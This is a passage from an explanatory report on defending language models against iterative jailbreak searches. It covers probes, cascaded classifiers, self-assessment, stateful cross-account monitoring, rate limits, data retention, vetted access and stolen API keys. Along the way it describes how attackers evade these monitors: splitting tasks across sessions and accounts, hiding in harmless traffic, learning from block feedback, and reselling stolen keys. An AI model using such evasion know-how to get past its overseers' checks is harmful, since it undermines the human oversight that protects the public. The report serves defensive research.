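| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The amount of computing required clearly fell. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run the model. The improvement in security is much less certain because the counts are so small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable per query, the last would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. Chance would often produce a gap as large as the one between the last two systems.

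Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours of attack. The version without the probe also withstood its bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Hours of testing are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who tested the system and what software they used.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The drop is about 32% when measured against the older pair of classifiers in the table. The two intermediate systems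 refused less than the final one.

### Passing doubtful requests to a larger model

Google DeepMind built probes for cyberattacks, a harder subject because a defender and an attacker may ask nearly the same question. The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* are applied only to the request, so they can act before the model answers but cannot catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request.

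A probe's score s decides what happens next, using two thresholds:

- If s is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If s is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- If s lies between them, a larger model reads the request and decides.

Moving the thresholds further apart sends more requests to the larger model, which costs more. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the larger model, error was lowest when Flash received about 8% of requests. Using Flash for every request was less accurate because the probe correctly judged some requests that Flash got wrong. One combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

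These are the error rates for the researchers' chosen probe, Flash, and a simple probe that averages its score over the whole request:

| Error | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 11.4% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 99.1% |
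| Attacks over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 63.3% |
| Attacks reworded by Gemini 2.5 Pro missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 47.6% |

The averaging probe fails on long prompts because a few harmful lines hardly change the average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The chosen probe instead uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but raised the training cost 22-fold.

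The researchers set the thresholds to protect ordinary users, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Even so, neither the probe nor Flash is accurate enough to be relied on alone. The last row matters most for refinement loops, since a single rewording by a capable model got many attacks past each system. The researchers acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Google still used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, where they can stop less determined users using little compute.

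### Newer safeguards on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that with this "safety margin", a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only routine work, such as finding simple bugs, while the dangerous requests stay blocked. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the customer and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

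The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

The margin was unpopular with customers, and Anthropic has narrowed it for biology. It had launched the model with a very broad biology classifier to avoid delaying the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with expert advice, describing harmless uses in more detail. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%, though the classifier still blocks virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm.

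Fable 5 also checks its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After each answer, the model receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involved a harmful request. It names the type of harm, gives a priority for human review and adds a sentence of explanation. This takes little extra compute because the system has already processed the conversation and the assessment adds only a few tokens. The assessment comes too late to block the answer, but it can help Anthropic find misuse and improve its other classifiers.

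At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversation that both missed. A jailbreak that misleads the model during the conversation might also mislead it during self-assessment. Even so, since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

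### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Because nearly all requests are harmless, a classifier with a false positive rate of 1% or less can still raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a provider receives ten million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

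In general, the share of alarms that are real is

h × r / (h × r + (1 − h) × f),

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches (its recall), and f is the false positive rate. With h and r as in the example, the result depends heavily on f:

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
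| 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The reasonable responses to an alarm depend on these numbers. Blocking 10,000 harmless requests out of ten million may be acceptable, especially if another model can answer them. Closing an account after a single alarm would punish about 111 innocent customers for every attacker.

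A second check by a larger model can remove most of the false alarms. If it rereads the 10,090 flagged requests, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 100 false alarms and 86 true ones remain. But this works only if the second model makes different mistakes. If one classifier wrongly flags a harmless question about toxins, another may well flag it too.

Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but makes the classifier miss more attacks. The provider can partly make up for this by combining weak signals from several requests, since an attacker's search usually sends many similar prompts, while an innocent customer may trigger only one alarm.

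### Defences against attackers who adapt

A classifier's recall on a fixed set of jailbreaks can be a poor predictor of its performance against an attacker who revises each prompt after a failure. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of 12 published defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero.

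Defences built into the model did no better than those around it. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of attacks in a standard test but 96% of adaptive attacks. Circuit Breakers, a training method against jailbreaks, failed against adaptive attacks 100% of the time. For two defences that use special prompts to keep an AI agent on its user's task, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

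Three of the four detectors the researchers tested let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful prompts looked like ordinary business instructions, so a stricter detector would also have blocked legitimate text. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

In every scenario, at least one of more than 500 human testers broke the defence. This does not show that a typical attacker would succeed. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time in a selected group of scenarios that humans also attempted.

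The attackers also had the advantage of large computing budgets. When they targeted the detectors, their search received the confidence score and verdict on each attempt, information that a provider can largely withhold. Three of the detectors were small language models trained to recognise known attacks, mostly prompt injections. They are much weaker than the classifiers that protect Claude, which the study didn't test.

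The results therefore don't show that an outsider could break Anthropic's or Google's current safeguards as easily, although experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks for one of Anthropic's stronger systems.

Some defences fail even when attackers do not adapt to them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026) audited six defences that screen or alter prompts, using six open models and 100 public jailbreak prompts written in ordinary language. Many of these defences date from a time when automated attacks often added strings of gibberish to a request. A filter that looks for statistically strange text caught none of the attacks in 3,000 trials. SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt to disrupt attacks, sometimes increased the attacks' success rate.

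Another defence watches a conversation for growing signs of harm. In the researchers' version, each turn i adds evidence e_i to a running total:

G_i = max(0, G_(i−1) + e_i).

The monitor stops the conversation when G, its running total of evidence of an attack, reaches a threshold. Evidence of innocence lowers the total but can't take it below zero, so a long harmless opening does not protect a later attack. The monitor caught only 12.11% of successful jailbreaks, because attackers had split their requests into turns that each looked harmless and the total never grew. The original proposal did not specify how to add up the evidence, so the researchers chose this method, and another could perform differently. A classifier that reads the whole exchange might also recognise the harmful request that the turns form together.

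### Keeping part of the detector secret

In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used open classifiers and a probe to measure how much a private copy of a detector helps an attacker. At a 1% false positive rate, each monitor missed at least 79% of the harmful answers.

Their alternative uses a secret key, which is a randomly chosen direction in the space of the model's activations. The provider trains the model so that its activations point in that direction when it gives a harmful answer and the opposite way when it gives a harmless one. To check an answer, the provider measures how closely the activations match the key. An attacker can build a similar system, but it will have a different key, so a prompt that evades the copy often fails against the real one. The method cut the evasion rate by more than half.

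The result has limits. The main tests used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and the method missed between 34% and 68% of harmful answers even when the attackers had not adapted to it. Aremu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker never learns the monitor's verdict. That is realistic if the provider uses the monitor only to review conversations afterwards, but not if the provider uses it to block answers, because each block reveals the verdict.

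### Repair after a jailbreak

New jailbreaks keep appearing, so a provider also needs to respond quickly when it finds one. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes that a language model write many jailbreaks similar to the new one, and that the developer retrain an input classifier on them. With one example of each type of jailbreak, the paper's best method cut success rates by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on new variants.

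The difference between those factors matters to an attacker running a search. Suppose a jailbreak works 48% of the time before the repair. A 240-fold reduction leaves a success rate of 0.2%, or one in 500 attempts, while a 15-fold reduction leaves 3.2%, or about one in 31. An attacker who can find a variant would therefore succeed 16 times as often as one who reuses the original jailbreak.

Anthropic had to make a repair of this kind in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. After the US government learned of their report, it applied export controls to Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check customers' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It trained a new classifier to detect the reported technique,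 and the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. This trade-off is hard to avoid when a jailbreak resembles ordinary work, as this one did. Anthropic argued that the technique exposed no capability unique to Fable 5, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A provider that patched every such jailbreak as quickly could soon make its model much less useful to programmers.

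Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks before deciding how urgently to respond. The draft scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many harmful tasks it unlocks, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others can find it. By this scale, a finished prompt that works on the first try is more serious than one that needs skilled work and many retries. Anthropic has also opened a bounty programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

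A repair may not last, because a classifier can learn the wording or format of the examples instead of their harmful purpose. Nasr and colleagues found the same weakness in defences that train the model on a fixed set of attacks. They argue that lasting robustness requires generating new attacks throughout training, and even that protects only against the types of attack used in training. Coding agents such as RedDarwin's make the problem worse because they can revise a blocked attack automatically.

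Training on more examples also can't fix a classifier that lacks the information it needs. An answer in code words may look innocent even to a classifier that has seen many similar answers, so Anthropic let the classifier read the request as well. Such a change takes longer than retraining an existing classifier, and this one raised running costs until the researchers found cheaper designs.

The provider also has to discover the jailbreak before fixing it. The provider can't see a search run on a private copy of the classifier, and a successful prompt may look like normal traffic. Anthropic now requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly so it can investigate jailbreaks its classifiers missed.

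## Detecting the search across requests and accounts

A successful jailbreak may look like ordinary business text, but the search that produced it is harder to hide. A refinement loop sends many versions of one request, and most early versions fail. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes repeated near-duplicates of refused requests as a strong sign of an iterative jailbreak. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time misses this pattern, so detecting it takes stateful monitoring, which keeps a record and combines evidence from many requests, sessions or accounts.

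The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that an automated search can defeat deployed classifiers using only yes-or-no feedback. Providers therefore need to watch the volume of flagged queries as well as the content of each query.

### Counting flags

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 0.1% of an ordinary customer's, and that the flags are independent. The chance of at least k flags in n requests is

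Σ C(n, i) × f^i × (1 − f)^(n−i), for i from k to n,

where f is the flag rate and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i requests out of n. Over 200 requests, the attacker collects ten flags on average and the ordinary customer 0.2. About 97% of attackers would reach five flags, compared with about two in a million ordinary customers. A signal far too weak to justify blocking a single request therefore becomes strong evidence when the provider counts it.

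Counting flags works only when the search is long. An attacker who makes 30 calls would reach five flags less than 2% of the time, and RedDarwin's agent needed at most ten calls per request.

Real flags are not independent either, because some honest customers work on subjects that repeatedly set off the classifier. A security researcher with a flag rate of 2% would have a 37% chance of getting at least five flags in 200 requests.

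Attackers can also spread the 200 requests over more accounts. With 40 accounts, each sends five requests, and all five would have to be flagged to reach the limit. The chance that this happens to any of the 40 is about one in 80,000. Lowering the limit to a single flag would catch about nine of the 40 accounts, but also 18% of the ordinary customers who send 200 requests. The attack still produces ten flags in total, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together.

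### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. An attacker can change a picture so slightly that people hardly notice, yet the classifier gives it the wrong label. An attacker without access to the classifier's internals finds such a change by submitting many almost identical pictures.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed looking for that sequence. Their system stores a compact numerical code for every picture an account submits. It measures the average distance between each new picture and the 50 most similar earlier ones, and raises an alarm if that distance falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger the alarm.

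Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed about 14,700 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, while the other needed about 325,000 and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm per 51 queries, which is almost the highest rate possible for a detection method that compares each picture with 50 others. If every alarm closed an account, the attack that needed fewer queries would still use up nearly 300 accounts to alter one picture.

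That protection depends on accounts being costly. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes later defences, such as Blacklight, that don't depend on this. Blacklight compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and rejects close matches, so opening new accounts doesn't help. Existing attacks had a 0% success rate against it.

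Feng, Fawaz and colleagues then designed attacks that used each rejection to infer what the defence counted as similar, and adjusted their queries accordingly. Success rates against the best defences rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several sets of images. The attacks still worked well against several modified defences that the researchers tried.

A monitor that refuses a request as soon as it detects a pattern gives a jailbreaker the same kind of feedback. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before closing an account, which makes it harder for the attacker to tell what triggered the alarm. For a chatbot provider, however, one of those further queries may get a harmful answer.

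Jailbreak searches are also much shorter than these image attacks, and an attacker can completely reword a sentence without changing its meaning. A monitor for language models therefore has to compare meanings, and from far fewer examples.

### Watching one user over time

An attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts may leave no near-duplicates. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how hard these parts are to detect. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. Against GPT-5, the best splitting method correctly answered 50.6% of the paper's dangerous biology questions, compared with 18.7% for the best jailbreak. On several older models, jailbreaks did as well or better.

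Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier, scored the attackers' prompts one at a time. Its AUROC (0.5 is chance) was 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on questions split into parts. Training it on a fifth of the prompts raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

Brown and colleagues then classified users instead of prompts, using histories of 10 to 400 queries. Reading only a user's latest queries worked until the attacker added harmless ones, which pushed the harmful ones out of the set being read. Brown and colleagues therefore kept the 30 prompts that a classifier had scored as most harmful, however old, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

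Harmless padding still raised the false positive rate considerably. One likely reason is that an honest user's 30 most suspicious prompts look more suspicious as the user's history grows.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what the model has supplied to each user rather than how suspicious each request looked. Experts first list the components of a harmful project, such as a phishing kit. After each session, a language model marks which components appeared in the answers, and the system adds these marks to the user's total. Repeated or harmless sessions add nothing, and padding does not remove marks. The system flags a user who has received a set share of the list.

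The researchers split two harmful projects into parts and tried them on nine models. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when all the parts arrived in one prompt, 26% when they arrived one by one in the same conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. Judging each session separately detected 44.6% of attacks. Adding up the components detected 75.0%, and a method much like the buffer of suspicious prompts detected 72.0%. With 336 test cases, the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

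Magnet's precision was about 95% on a balanced test set, which implies that it falsely flagged roughly 3.6% of the harmless cases. At that rate, if one user in 10,000 were an attacker, the provider would flag about 360 innocent users for every attacker on its system. The list also covers only projects that experts have thought of in advance.

Both methods assume that the attacker uses a single account. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or IP address, but have not tested the idea.

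### Linking accounts by what they ask

Attackers have already spread work this way. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets. The attackers' software split the operation into small jobs that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

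Brown and colleagues built a similar attack to test defences. They gave hard cybersecurity exercises to an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which passed narrow parts of each exercise to GPT-5.2 agents that never saw the whole task. The open model solved none of the exercises alone but 37–40% with this help. At modest false positive rates, a standard monitor caught nearly every attack that kept the parts in one conversation but only about 20% of those that spread them across several.

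Their defence groups requests by meaning, whichever account they come from. It handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor, in this case GPT-4.1 mini, reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system compares this list with the centre of each existing cluster of related requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster and updates the centre, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
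4. The cluster stores its suspicious entries, without duplicates, in order of their scores.
5. If the new request scores high, or the cluster's highest scores add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries. It then allows or refuses the request.

The grouping makes this fast enough for live traffic. Comparing a request with the cluster centres takes about d × M operations, where d is the number of values in each embedding and M is the number of clusters. M is much smaller than N, the number of stored conversations. Comparing the request with every conversation would take about d × N operations, and regrouping all the conversations would take about d × N². Few requests reached the fifth step, so about 99% of traffic had little extra delay.

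To test the monitor, the researchers hid attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations:

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also stopped attacks about 30% earlier. At a looser setting, with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4. The researchers counted a missed attack at its full length, so some of this gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

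These results are promising but still far from what a provider needs. The 1.47% refusal rate for harmless conversations is about 30 times the 0.05% rate at which Anthropic's latest published classifier system flagged traffic, although the first rate counts conversations and the second counts queries. The traffic was also simulated from recordings of coding and web agents, which may include few of the security professionals whose work looks most like an attack.

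### How harmless traffic hides an attack

Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and the earlier flag rates help explain why. Suppose the attacker's 200 requests land in a cluster with 2,000 similar harmless ones. The cluster would collect 12 flags on average, compared with 2.2 for a harmless cluster of the same size. An alarm set at nine flags would catch the attack about 85% of the time and go off for fewer than 0.1% of harmless clusters.

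With 20,000 harmless requests in the cluster, the averages become 30 and 20.2. Keeping false alarms below 0.1% now requires a limit of 36 flags, and the attack reaches it only about 16% of the time. Major providers handle far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, so a useful monitor has to form clusters that contain little besides the attack.

Smaller clusters create a different problem, because changes of vocabulary can scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters and delay the review. This happened when six red-teamers, who could see the monitor's scores and clusters, spent two months trying to defeat it with more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. The researchers then had the monitor draw on a set of related clusters instead of one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates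 and showed the final judge only the most suspicious entries.

In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same attack in new sessions and under new identities. This result matters more for refinement loops than the distributed attacks do. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while more text within the same conversation improved detection only at first.

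The monitor also detected 528 of 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead its final judge. But the red-teamers were a small group working on the same exercises, so their attempts may have been more alike than those of unconnected criminals would be. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who tries very hard to disguise an attack can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

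### Rate limits

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time. It has to leave room for customers who run busy programs, so a search of a few dozen calls will fit under almost any practical limit. A limit slows longer searches more, but an attacker can split them across accounts. At 100 requests a day per account, the 10,000 attempts that Best-of-N made on a single harmful request would take 100 days on one account and two and a half days on 40 accounts.

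Limiting flagged requests separates attackers from customers better than limiting all requests. If five flags paused an account for a day, the attacker in the example would send about 100 requests before each pause, and the ordinary customer about 5,000.

OpenAI applies a slower version of this idea. When an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the requests continue, it cuts off access to the model, usually after seven days. A week gives an honest organisation time to find the user responsible, but an automated search can finish in minutes. For its most capable cybersecurity models, OpenAI can suspend access while it reviews the activity.

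The provider also has to decide whether to count flags per customer or per end user. One API customer may run an app with thousands of users, and blocking that customer because of a single attacker would cut off all of them. OpenAI therefore asks customers to attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each end user, so that it can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The identifiers are optional for most customers, and OpenAI relies on the customer to stop a blocked user from opening a new account.

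*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes measuring such penalties by how long they delay an attacker. Testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost them, and the developer adds the time it takes to get a replacement. If a monitor closes an account every 100 requests and a new one takes two hours to get, a search of 1,000 requests takes about 20 hours longer, while a ten-request attack is usually not delayed.

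### Telling honest optimisers from attackers

A developer who uses GEPA to improve a customer-service prompt also sends hundreds of similar requests, so a detector based on similarity may flag harmless use. The same problem arose with images, where *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that such a detector may flag a series of stills from a security camera.

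The better clue is that a jailbreak search keeps returning to something the model has refused, while most honest optimisation concerns harmless tasks and draws few flags. But legitimate users can show the same pattern. A nurse whose question about overdoses is refused may reword it several times, and a company tuning a jailbreak detector has to send the model hundreds of real jailbreaks.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that protects hidden instructions from users who try to extract them over many turns. AdvGuard looks for a difference in how the requests relate to one another. It links each query to the most similar earlier one, picks out groups with unusually strong links, and uses a neural network to classify the pattern of links.

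AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attacks, with false positive rates of up to 3.4%. It also did well on types of attack left out of its training. These results suggest that the shape of a search can help detect attacks, but the system assumes that all the queries come from one session and does not consider attackers who use several accounts. Extracting hidden instructions is a narrower goal than jailbreaking, so the patterns may not carry over to jailbreaking.

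Checking the model's answers, as Magnet does, could help providers avoid flagging honest users who are optimising a prompt. Hundreds of versions of a customer-service prompt may look like an attacker's search, but they produce customer-service replies. Checking answers would not help detect a jailbreak search that has not yet succeeded, because it has produced nothing harmful.

The provider can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious cluster might justify a closer check of each new answer, which an honest developer would barely notice. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) proposes a defence that also leaves the account open. It updates itself whenever a rewritten jailbreak arrives, so that small changes do not get a rejected prompt accepted.

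Providers need much better evidence to suspend a customer, because mistakes take time to correct. In some OpenAI products, users can mark an answer as wrongly blocked, but OpenAI says this does not immediately lift checks on the account. They have to contact support and provide details such as the exact message and the request's identifier.

### What the provider has to keep

A monitor can compare a request only with what the provider has stored. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, answers and classifier results. An attacker can exploit the time limit by working slowly. If an attacker sends one request a day and 5% of requests are flagged, a 30-day log has less than a 2% chance of containing five or more flags.

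Longer storage would expose more of everyone's private conversations to thieves, courts and curious employees. Chen and colleagues had already raised the privacy risk of storing users' images and kept only a compact code for each. An embedding is a similarly compact way to store text, but because it captures a message's meaning, it also keeps some of the private information. Grouping requests by meaning also means that a customer's confidential request may be reviewed only because it resembles a stranger's.

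Some businesses, such as banks and hospitals, want zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not normally store their prompts and answers. The provider can still count flags. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers even when it doesn't keep the text. But counting flags does not show that two accounts are sending versions of the same request. OpenAI compensates by blocking individual suspicious cybersecurity requests from these customers, but this relies more on the single-request classifiers that a search is good at defeating.

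Anthropic set stricter data storage rules for its strongest models. According to its *API and data retention*, the 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 also covers Mythos 5 and the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both models, unless Anthropic expressly agrees otherwise. Anthropic records all human access to the data in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and deletes the data after 30 days unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

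Business customers objected that the rule made it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that should eventually give these customers the privacy of zero retention. It would keep the records for the same 30 days, but on servers that the customer chooses. If Anthropic can open the records only after an alarm, it could still investigate a suspicious account, but it could not search the text for links between customers who each look harmless.

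## Controlling access, and the alternative of open models

A provider that cannot search a customer's text can still check who the customer is. Ordinary API accounts often require little more than contact details and a payment method, so the provider may know very little about who is using them. That is why Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone when the June 2026 export controls took effect.

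A refinement loop depends on easy retries, and identity checks make retrying harder. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. An attacker who sends 22 independent versions has a 90% chance of getting at least one through, with almost no effort. If an identity check wrongly accepts 10% of attackers, an attacker needs 22 convincing false identities for the same chance. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned attacker can't return with just a new email address.

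### Vetted access

OpenAI uses identity to decide how much help a person gets with security work. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, it may ask applicants about their organisation, their planned defensive work and the account they expect to use, and approval is not automatic. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals also have to pass a government ID check and a bank-style "know your customer" check.

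Approved users get models whose safeguards interrupt security teaching and defensive coding less often. When OpenAI expanded the programme in April 2026, it offered users in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained for defensive work, with fewer restrictions. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI reasons that the same cyber tools serve attack and defence, so access should depend on who is using them and how, as well as on the request.

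Anthropic was much more selective with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for wide release. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only about 40 organisations were getting access, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. A small programme leaves most defenders out, but it is easier to protect. If each member had a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their account, the chance of at least one loss would be about 4% with 40 members and 95% with 3,000. (An organisation has many employees, so the real difference is smaller.)

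In biology, too, the same request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 still blocks some virology and toxicology work, and proof that a customer works in a suitable laboratory would help separate the legitimate requests from the rest. But an ID check can't establish a person's intentions. A vetted employee can still misuse the model, though investigators would have a name to start from.

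Vetted accounts also attract thieves. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, a secret that stays on a physical device and nobody can type into a fake website. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but return to standard access.

### Stolen keys

Criminals can avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. A program that calls an API sends a key, a secret string that identifies the account to bill, and anyone who steals the key can use the account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes such thefts that Mandiant, Google's incident response team, investigated. The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on both sides of the Pacific.

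*LLMjacking* (David, 2026), an account of Google's findings, reports that some victims received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that some bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Several victims had never turned on an AI service. The attackers stole keys to their general cloud accounts, turned on the service themselves and ran up the charges within minutes or hours.

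One group collected corporate AI keys from public code on GitHub and tested each with a request for a single token of output, too small to trigger the victim's detection tools. Another built a fake portal and persuaded people to paste in access tokens from the real service, which let it bypass passwords and multifactor authentication. Passkeys don't prevent this second attack, because they protect the login and the user copies the token after logging in.

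Some of the stolen access goes to resellers that Google calls LLM mixers, which pool many victims' keys, sell subscriptions, track each subscriber's use and hide where requests come from. One service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and Google believes it runs on stolen keys. One attacker made more than 500,000 API calls in under eight hours, enough for 50 of the Best-of-N searches described earlier, at 10,000 attempts each.

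This undermines several defences. The victim pays for the calls, so a large query budget costs the attacker almost nothing. If the provider detects a search and closes the account, the victim loses access and the mixer moves its subscriber to another key. Many unrelated people may also send requests through one stolen account, which makes its history hard to interpret.

A banned attacker may buy access from a reseller instead. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) described thieves selling access to people whose provider had banned them and to buyers in sanctioned countries. SecurityBrief reports that demand for stolen Gemini, Claude and coding-tool accounts has risen sharply and that average marketplace prices have more than doubled in 2026. Prices may have risen because access controls are making accounts harder to get, or only because more criminals want them.

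Providers can catch some of this theft without reading prompts. If a company that has never used an AI service suddenly makes thousands of calls a minute, someone has probably stolen one of its keys. A hard spending limit, set low for new services, would cap the company's bill and stop the attacker's search.

### Researchers who get locked out

Stricter checks also exclude people who should pass. In October 2026, users accused OpenAI of locking out honest researchers. Complaints alone can't show how often this happens, but a provider could show it by publishing how many applicants it rejects, how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. Independent researchers are especially likely to be shut out because they may have no employer to vouch for them.

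Advocates of a safe harbour want AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith and report what they find. The promise about bans matters more to someone who runs refinement loops, because automatic monitoring can close an account long before lawyers get involved. A safe harbour is difficult to apply because an honest search sends the same requests as an attack, and an attacker can claim to be testing.

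Registration would help with that. A researcher could name the account, the subject and a query limit before starting, and the provider could exempt the account from automatic bans while still monitoring it. The provider would also collect traffic from known searches, which it needs to train its detectors.

Bug bounties are more limited, because the company chooses the target and decides which results deserve payment. One of Anthropic's classifier systems withstood its bounty programme, but outside experts later broke it, which is a good argument for protecting uninvited testers as well as paying invited ones. A bounty may also go unclaimed simply because the prize was too small for the work involved.

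### Running the whole loop privately

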